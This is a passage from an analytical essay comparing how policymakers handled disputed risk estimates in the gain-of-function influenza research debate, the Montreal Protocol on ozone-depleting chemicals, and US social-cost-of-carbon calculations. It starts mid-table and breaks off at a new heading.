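| Counting ten staff, where the national average was 34 people per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
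| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 |
| Subtotal: chance of infection | about 2,000 |
| Less virus given off by treated staff | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Poorer spread among humans | 2 |
| Subtotal: chance of spread | 20,000 |
| Total | about 40 million |

The gap between the two estimates depends heavily on which accident records one uses. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited BSL3 laboratories run by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, or 100,000 times Fouchier's rate per person. With those records, the estimates are about two billion times apart, although someone with access to Fouchier's laboratory may not work there full time.

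The estimates differ only on how likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic. The two sides were closer on what research they would accept. Lipsitch and Inglesby strongly supported research on dangerous pathogens when the risk of a pandemic was negligible, and Fouchier wanted the experiments to resume only in laboratories with precautions like his. The two sides also disagreed about how useful the experiments were, so agreeing on the risk might not have ended the argument.

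### What the replies left standing

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step. One objection was that if nobody has seen an event in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n per laboratory-year, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing nothing. With n at 2,044, the upper limit is about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had started with. The proper n would count only BSL3 laboratories working on viruses, which would make n smaller and the limit higher.

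They called the factor of 10 for Fouchier's cabinets and training arbitrary, and Fouchier himself had written that the size of the benefit was unknown. They also argued that he had counted some protections twice, since many of the workers in the national records had been vaccinated and would have received prompt treatment. The 0.2% was largely the rate at which people became infected despite those protections.

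They thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They knew of no data to support the other factor of 100, for quarantine. Part of their own range came from a simulation that already assumed health officials would try to contain any infection they detected.

More basically, one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take antivirals nor go into quarantine. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together could not reduce the risk of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they worked in the other nine cases. Fouchier multiplied their effects as though each always had a chance to work. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In each, staff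 took dangerous material out of a BSL3 laboratory, mistakenly believing it was safe, and the laboratory's cabinets could not protect the people who received it.

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, tested how much the expected death toll depended on the chance of spread. In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), he accepted Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years and assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic, with 140 million deaths if it did. The expected toll was 14 deaths per laboratory per year, and he argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that toll. If the chance of spread is one in 100,000, roughly what Fouchier proposed, the same calculation gives about one death per laboratory every 700 years.

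Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that Klotz had given no reason for preferring 10%. But he accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: the factor of 10 needed further analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses that researchers were studying, and safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He did not give a new total.

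Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory can be much safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should account for this. His final figure is still hard to believe. SARS viruses alone have escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years, according to Undark. Fouchier's reply to such arguments was that a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. Some researchers blame a laboratory accident for a flu epidemic in 1977, but he said that nobody knows what happened and that precautions at the time were limited.

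Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited a general reason to distrust very small risk estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues had pointed out that the chance of an error in an analysis can be greater than the probability it produces. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong and that the true risk is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in ten million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate, so a government that trusted him almost completely would still have to plan for a much larger risk than he calculated.

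### Deaths and benefits

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the deaths in a pandemic by multiplying a world population of 7 billion by the share infected in past flu pandemics (24% to 38%) and by a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million figure was probably a slip, because they then reported an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. A 0.01% chance of 17 million deaths gives about 1,700, while the same chance of 2 million gives only 200. Harvard's repository copy of the article still has the original range. Undark later reported a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion, which fits the inputs.

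Fouchier thought these death tolls unrealistic because the 60% fatality rate for H5N1 was based only on confirmed cases, which left out people with mild infections who never saw a doctor. He added that no ferret had died after catching the altered virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that only six ferrets had caught it that way, and that zero deaths in six is compatible with a fatality rate as high as 46%.

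They also argued that his doubts about ferrets weakened his own case. If a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, the experiments are less dangerous, but they are also less useful for predicting which natural strains threaten people. If a quarter of such viruses were deadly and transmissible in humans, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but health officials who used the results to identify dangerous natural strains would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued in his January letter that researchers could still use ferrets to learn how airborne spread works, just as immunologists use mice. That is a reasonable defence of basic science, but it gives up some of the practical benefit that supporters had claimed.

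Fouchier's broadest argument was that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, a natural pandemic is roughly 30 to 300 times more likely than one from a single laboratory. But the laboratory's risk adds to the natural risk, so the research has to reduce the natural risk by enough to offset it. If both kinds of pandemic would be equally deadly, each year of the laboratory's operation would have to remove between 0.3% and 3% of one year's natural risk to break even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, and one part in a billion on Fouchier's.

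Nobody has a good measure of that reduction. At an NSABB meeting in January 2016, Dan Jernigan of the CDC said the work helped with vaccines, treatments and rapid assessment of new viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to compare these benefits with what the same money could achieve in other flu research. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines.

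### The Gryphon analysis

To get an independent assessment, NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* puts the contract at $1.1 million. Gryphon completed the 1,021-page analysis in 2016. It modelled many kinds of accident and the chains of events that could turn one into a catastrophe. Its model of a virus escaping to birds included the volume of air a duck breathes in a minute.

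According to Undark, Gryphon expected one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years across all US influenza and coronavirus laboratories, with about a 1 in 250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic. Together these estimates imply one pandemic about every 750 to 2,100 years.

The two numbers rest on very different evidence. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, explained that the draft's 1 in 250 came from models of seasonal flu, in which an infected worker had a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak and a local outbreak had a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic. Gryphon had almost no data on the infection rate. It knew of no infections in 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal flu, over 20 years, and in one calculation it assumed that three had gone unreported.

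Klotz adapted the draft's figures to altered bird flu. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% per laboratory per year. Gryphon estimated that the stricter precautions of a SARS laboratory would reduce infections to about 3% of that rate. If 1 in 250 of the remaining infections started a pandemic, there would be one pandemic per 5.6 million laboratory-years.

| Source of the estimate | Laboratory-years per pandemic |
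|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | 5.6 million |
| Fouchier | at least 33 billion |

The middle figure is hundreds to thousands of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and at least 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's. It depends on the three assumed infections, so it is not a neutral compromise. Klotz also argued that one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak, which would make the risk 50 times higher. Even without that correction, he calculated about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year and called for a ban on making live bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals.

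Critics attacked Gryphon's analysis from both sides, according to the minutes in NSABB (2016). Inglesby said that the benefits mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. He also objected to using the 1918 flu virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history, as the standard of comparison. A very dangerous new virus can look like a modest addition to the risk when compared with 1918 flu. Fouchier complained that Gryphon had ignored the additional precautions at laboratories like his. He called its estimate of absolute risk hypothetical because nobody had recorded an infection with the relevant viruses.

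Rocco Casagrande, who led the work at Gryphon, largely agreed about the estimates of absolute risk. He told the meeting that they were the weakest part of the assessment and should not be the basis for policy. Gryphon had more confidence in its comparisons between experiments. For instance, it concluded that a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. It also found that making coronaviruses more transmissible could raise the risk significantly.

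Ritterson and Casagrande later explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the United States had no comprehensive system for tracking accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories. Human error was the main source of risk, but Gryphon found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories and had to take most of its error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. In its models, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. This weakens the case for greatly lowering a laboratory's risk estimate because of its equipment.

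Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analysis specialist at Carnegie Mellon University who advised the NSABB's review, had doubted from the start that a formal analysis was possible without better data. He told Undark that Gryphon had been conscientious but that its report was "essentially unauditable", because it was too long and complex for outsiders to check. The report looked authoritative but gave no guidance on what to do with its numbers. Casagrande came to wonder whether two pages would have been better, because, he said, readers on any side could find something in so much material to support their case.

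A shorter report would have been easier to use, but it would not have supplied the missing data. No one had said how much risk was too much, either. Ritterson and Casagrande thought the lack of absolute numbers left this question open and distracted from the policy debate. The NSABB working group's draft proposed funding an experiment only if, among other conditions, its benefits justified its risks and no safer method would do. Under that test, a reviewer who shared Fouchier's risk estimate could approve almost anything, while one who shared Lipsitch and Inglesby's might reject the same proposals. Both sides could accept the wording mainly because it let reviewers decide which estimate to use.

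### From review to ban

The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and at the end of that year NIH began funding the research again. Under a new framework, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to consider the risks and benefits of a proposed experiment before recommending whether to fund it. They did this in private, although the NSABB and the Obama White House had recommended more openness. Daniel Rozell, who studies science policy at Stony Brook University, told Undark that the process had ended close to where it began, and wondered whether it had been a "fig leaf".

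The 2017 rules also did little to improve the estimates. The NSABB had recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, but the White House guidance did not address it. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and accident tracking, about a tenth of 1% of the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. They cited aviation, where a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people a few weeks after another airline had narrowly avoided an accident with the same cause. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. US regulators then created a no-fault reporting system, and accident rates fell by about two-thirds over the following decades, though other improvements may have contributed. A similar system for laboratories could have narrowed the dispute over infection rates.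 The chance of spread, which accounts for a factor of 20,000, would have been harder to measure.

The COVID-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that a laboratory accident might have caused it, brought the issue back. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the 2017 framework with older rules on research that people could misuse. Scientists and their institutions were to identify risky proposals, and federal departments would review those that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

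On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Its definition covered research that could have significant consequences for society and involved any of seven kinds of result, including making a pathogen more harmful or more resistant to treatment. NIH then had researchers suspend dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis. The replacement policy did not appear until July 2026, about ten months late, so the suspension lasted more than a year.

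The 2026 policy bans federal funding for defined categories of research. The main argument for a ban is that nobody has to agree on the probability of a pandemic for each proposal. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, suggested a similar rule to the NSABB in 2016. He thought scientists should not try to create an agent that is highly transmissible, highly virulent and not found in nature, though he allowed that regulators might need to make exceptions. If other methods can answer most of the same scientific questions, as Lipsitch and Inglesby argued, science would lose little from such a ban even if the danger turns out to be small.

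If research is banned by category, the dispute becomes one about how to define the categories. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned in 2014 that the term "gain of function" was misleadingly broad, because it also describes experiments that have nothing to do with pandemics. They wanted a pause followed by a quantitative assessment of specific kinds of experiment, so a broad permanent ban would go further than they proposed. Categories can also be too narrow. Joseph McDade, a member of the NSABB, cautioned in 2016 that people would treat anything missing from a list of restricted work as acceptable.

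People who think the risk is small object to the precautionary principle itself. Gigi Gronvall, then a colleague of Inglesby's, told the same meeting that a precautionary approach was short-sighted because it would sacrifice future public health benefits. She preferred rules that adapt as knowledge improves, together with better laboratory safety around the world. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, thought Gryphon had understated the danger of not doing important research. In their view, tighter safety rules would deal with most accidents without giving up the research results.

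A funding ban also leaves some of the risk that worries people with high estimates. It doesn't bind a laboratory that uses private or foreign money, and Lipsitch and Inglesby feared that the work would spread to countries with weaker safety standards. In the United States, the ban's effect depends on how officials classify individual grants, and they have not been very open about these decisions. In January 2026 GAO urged HHS to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks. The executive branch made all of the rules, from the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban, so a later president could easily lift the ban without asking Congress.

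## The ozone layer: a treaty built to be adjusted

The US rules on gain-of-function research changed whenever an administration decided to rewrite them. Governments agreed on more durable rules for the chemicals thinning the ozone layer. In 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the size of the danger, governments signed a treaty with mild limits and a procedure for changing them. Within five years they had used the procedure twice and replaced the original 50% cut with a ban.

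The main chemicals were *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen next. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule, and two reactions follow:

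Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second frees the chlorine atom to react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound. Many CFCs stay in the atmosphere for half a century or more. If a government waited for proof of harm before acting, the damage would therefore continue for decades afterward.

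### Estimates that rose and fell

The National Academy of Sciences estimated four times how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates moved mainly because chemists kept remeasuring how fast the gases react with one another. The highest central figure was four to eight times the lowest, a much smaller gap than the one over laboratory pandemics. But nobody had yet clearly observed a worldwide loss of ozone, and by 1984 a party that favored a low estimate could fairly say that the danger had shrunk each time the Academy assessed it since 1979.

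In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models covered only reactions between gases and the Antarctic loss depends on cloud particles. A ring of wind around Antarctica traps very cold air in which clouds form, and interactions with the cloud particles allow chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026). The Academy's range of 2% to 4% therefore did not account for the process that did the most damage. Scientists didn't firmly establish that CFCs were responsible until after the treaty was signed, so the negotiators had to rely on the existing models.

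### The parties before 1987

The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, and in 1978 it banned CFCs in most spray cans. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but maintained that the evidence fell short. It cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 an American industry group endorsed international limits on the growth of CFC production. The companies already faced rules at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors.

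The European Community wanted a cap on the capacity of its factories. Since these were running below capacity, output could have kept growing under the cap for years. The Community exported much of what it made, and West Germany was more willing to make cuts than Britain or France. Orszag and Dinan note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, though the United States was later the more reluctant of the two to limit greenhouse gases.

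Ronald Reagan's administration was divided too. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. Officials at the Interior Department, the budget office and the White House science office thought the evidence too weak for that. The press reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative, and the resulting ridicule hurt his side. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then concluded that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs, and in June 1987 Reagan backed a strong treaty.

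### How the treaty works

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its first limits were a compromise between the American and European positions. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. The limits applied to each country's total use, with the tonnage of each chemical multiplied by a score for how much ozone it destroys. CFC-12 scores 1.0 and CFC-115 scores 0.6, so a country could use an extra three tonnes of CFC-12 if it gave up five tonnes of CFC-115. This let each country start with the cheapest cuts.

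Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the last step, a 50% cut, would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of total use, decided otherwise. Members who doubted the danger could sign knowing that the cut might be cancelled if new evidence was reassuring, but they would first have to persuade that majority.

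At least every four years, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The technology panel includes engineers from the companies that use the chemicals, and these engineers often know before regulators do which uses a country can give up.

After each review, the members can *adjust* the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. A member must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting. If the meeting cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority had to represent at least half of the members' total use. Since 1990, it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The change can be as small as one number. At their seventh meeting,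 the members tightened a limit on HCFCs, weaker ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs, by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight", as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out to profit from lax rules would lose most of its customers and suppliers as membership grew.

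Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to meet each limit, and factories elsewhere could slightly exceed their own production limits to supply them. These terms did not persuade China and India to join, because both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching, and both countries then joined. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

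### CFC-12, from a halving to a ban

In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had fallen over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, which included CFC-12, the standard coolant in car air conditioners and household refrigerators. The treaty's members tightened its limits in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much of the five CFCs combined an industrial country could use in a given year under each version of the treaty, as a share of its 1986 level.

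| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Developing countries froze their use of CFCs in 1999 and ended it in 2010. Developed and developing countries both kept small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Negotiators did not have to settle the argument over a ban in 1987, when it would probably have made the talks fail.

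### Why low estimates were enough

EPA estimated that the treaty would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits in 1985 dollars, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would have gained $1,373 billion for the same cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein argues that figures like these, which count only gains to Americans, explain why the Reagan administration supported the treaty.

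The benefits were about 170 times the costs. The break-even probability was therefore about 0.6%, so an official who gave EPA's forecast only a 1% chance of being right, and expected no benefit otherwise, should still have supported the treaty. For the United States acting alone, the break-even probability was about 1.5%. The swings in the Academy's estimates were far too small to matter by comparison. If the harm were an eighth of what EPA expected, roughly the ratio of the lowest Academy figure to the highest, the benefits would still be 21 times the costs.

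The discount rate matters more than the chemistry. Most of the deaths in the forecast lay far in the future, and EPA used a low rate of about 2% a year. At 7%, a benefit 50 years away is worth about 11 times less than at 2%, and one 100 years away about 120 times less. An official who applied the higher rate and took the most skeptical view of the science could have opposed the treaty. EPA also assumed that CFC use would keep growing without controls, whereas the Academy's figures were based on no growth. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs by enough to outweigh any one of these objections, and probably two.

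*Doomsday Déjà vu*, from the free-market advocacy group the Competitive Enterprise Institute, disputes the verdict from the low-estimate side. It calls the treaty a cautionary tale and denies that it averted a crisis or cost very little. Owners of old equipment did pay for repairs and replacements that early estimates could easily miss. But if the costs had been ten times EPA's figure, the benefits would still have been 17 times larger.

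### Self-interest, substitutes or design

Sunstein doubts that the ozone treaty solved a hard problem of cooperation. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does best by letting the others make the cuts, so all lose unless something binds them. But the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had, and he points out that many countries acted on their own. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, looked like a bad deal to American officials of both parties, and the United States stayed out.

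This explains American support well, which suggests that the treaty's procedures don't deserve all the credit. It explains other countries' behavior less well. Skin cancer was a risk in Britain too, but the British government still resisted, probably because Britain exported CFCs. China and India joined only after the members created a fund to pay them. Even the United States stood to get over 60% of its benefit from other countries' cuts, so it had good reason to want a treaty that they would join and obey.

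The economist Scott Barrett, on whose work Sunstein relies, gives the treaty's design more credit than Sunstein does. He accepts that the benefits were unusually large, but stresses enforcement and the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty. The trade limits dealt with that risk. Daniel Magraw argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that ozone depletion and climate change differ in more ways than Sunstein allows, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide to what governments do.

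Some of the cheap substitutes credited with the treaty's success became available only after it was signed. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were cheap and already on sale in the 1970s, which helps explain why the United States banned that use first. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, companies knew of promising chemicals in 1987 but had not finished testing them or built factories to make them. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, argued in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty created that market because companies now knew that CFC sales would shrink. His account flatters his own work, but it fits DuPont's behaviour, since the company slowed its research when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely. Low costs probably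 explain how quickly the limits fell to zero. If the substitutes had failed, the technology panel would have reported it, and the members could have stopped at a 50% cut.

The London meeting allows a rough test of the adjustment procedure, because the members adopted an adjustment and an amendment there on the same day. The adjustment, which tightened the limits on CFCs, took effect for every member on 7 March 1991, about eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, took effect in August 1992 and at first bound only the countries that had ratified it. The adjustment procedure saved well over a year, but it could not have produced the political will to tighten the limits. A lack of political will is also the weak point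 of the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets and revises its own climate target.

### Recovery, and a gap in the rules

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the official 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continued, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

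The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026, an unusually strong ring of polar wind produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA still considered recovery on track. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

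The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the Chinese government tightened enforcement. The members rely on air measurements to catch such cases, yet in November 2026 they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

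A legal use of the chemicals may now be a bigger problem. The limits exempt *feedstock*, chemicals that factories turn into other products such as plastics, because the members assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% of production, and production is growing. They estimate that if this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover 7 years later (range 6 to 11). MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years* gives the recovery date as 2073 instead of 2066, or 2065 if the leaks stopped completely. The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably take an amendment that each country has to ratify.

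## Climate policy: a damage estimate that each US administration rewrites

Since 2008, US agencies have estimated the *social cost of carbon* and used it to weigh the benefits of climate rules against their costs. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in today's money, that one more tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) will do. It includes lost harvests, property destroyed in natural disasters and changes in energy bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The members of the Montreal Protocol never had to agree on such a figure for CFCs. Successive US administrations have put the figure for CO2 anywhere from $1 to $380, and the current one has told agencies to stop using it.

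### How economists compute the figure

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon in four steps, which the economist Maureen Cropper set out in a review printed in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023). They project population, output and emissions, use a climate model to turn the emissions into warming, use a *damage function* to turn the warming into losses, and *discount* the losses by converting future amounts into their value today. They run these steps twice, the second time with some extra CO2 in a single year, and divide the difference in discounted losses by the number of extra tonnes.

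For very long periods, economists usually build the discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate at which people value welfare less just because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

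### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern estimated, in a review for the British government, that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had pioneered this kind of modelling, replied within weeks. They differed mainly in the discount rate they used. The table uses the values usually attributed to Stern's review and to Nordhaus's model of the following year.

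| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Suppose both agree that warming will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Discounted at 1.4% a year, that damage is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.014^100, or about $249 billion today. At 5.5%, it is worth $4.7 billion. A government that used Stern's 1.4% would pay up to 53 times as much to prevent the damage as one that used 5.5%.

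Swapping Stern's numbers into Nordhaus's formula one at a time shows where the factor of 53 comes from.

| Parameters | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| All Nordhaus's | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Stern's δ | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Stern's δ and η | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| All Stern's | 1.4% | $249 billion |

The growth rate, g, is a forecast, and here it accounts for a factor of two. The other two parameters, δ and η, account for a factor of about 26. If growth is swapped first, its factor rises to 3.8 and theirs falls to 14, because η multiplies g. In either order, most of the apparent disagreement about the stakes comes from δ and η, which set how much weight to give later and richer people.

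Nordhaus would not have accepted that these were purely moral choices. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2006), he argued that δ and η must be chosen together to match the returns that investors actually earn, so a low η requires a fairly high δ. Stern thought the only good reason to discount the welfare of future people was the chance that they will not exist, so he set δ at 0.1%. Later work has followed Nordhaus in looking to markets. *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (Newell, Pizer and Prest) fits both parameters to evidence on interest rates and uncertain growth. Such evidence can show what return savers accept for themselves, but not whether a government should apply the same rate to people who have not been born.

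Nordhaus's best argument was an example in which scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption now, about $7 trillion, to remove it. (With a constant population the formula gives nearer 8%, which is almost as strange.) He found the same effect in Stern's review itself. In one of its scenarios, average losses were under 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the review summarised them as a loss of 14.4% "now and forever". High discount rates have odd results too. At 5.5%, preventing a $1 trillion loss in 300 years is worth only about $106,000 today.

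Even so, Nordhaus called Stern's results correct "in sign if not in size". Both wanted governments to put a price on carbon. Nordhaus wanted the price to start low and rise, while Stern wanted deep emissions cuts at once.

### Damage functions and a very high estimate

Even with the same discount rate, Stern and Nordhaus would have had to guess how warming affects an economy. Nordhaus later admitted that studies of the impact were crude, dealt mostly with rich countries and seldom went beyond 2.5°C of warming. According to the code released as EPA's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, the agency's 2023 estimate gives equal weight to three damage functions: one built up from small regions, one built up from countries and one that pools published studies.

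The January 2026 revision of Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024) puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne, far higher than any of these estimates. It finds that 1°C of warming eventually cuts world output by over 20%. Economists had usually compared a country's hot years with its cooler ones, but Bilal and Känzig measured how output changed after natural swings in global temperature. They think earlier studies missed most of the harm because global temperature tracks damaging extreme weather more closely than a single country's temperature does.

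That would change American policy even for an official who counted only American losses. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported an early version in which each tonne of CO2 cost the United States alone $211. One study estimated that cutting emissions through the Inflation Reduction Act, the main climate law of the Biden years, cost $95 a tonne. By these estimates, the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country did, as it would have from cutting CFCs.

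The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. The planet has only one average temperature a year, so the method rests on a few dozen data points from decades that also contained oil shocks and financial crises. The results have also changed between drafts. Lazarus (2024), discussing *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, listed the social cost of carbon as $1,056 per tonne. The November 2024 draft had $1,367 and a 12% loss of output per degree. The loss per degree then rose by more than half while the cost per tonne fell, which suggests that the cost depends heavily on the growth model used to calculate it from the loss.

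According to Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, a 2026 replication of the paper and two other influential ones found that a few outlying observations drove the results. Pielke, a long-standing critic of such estimates, also thinks that comparing climate with GDP cannot give a meaningful answer. He likens the three papers to a 2024 study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, which its authors retracted after critics traced much of its result to faulty data from Uzbekistan. The EDHEC Climate Institute places Bilal and Känzig's estimate at the upper end of the current range and treats this as a reason to be careful with methods, not to dismiss the estimate. That is the better response, because if the data are too thin to establish a 20% loss, they are also too thin to establish that the loss is small.

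### The dismal theorem

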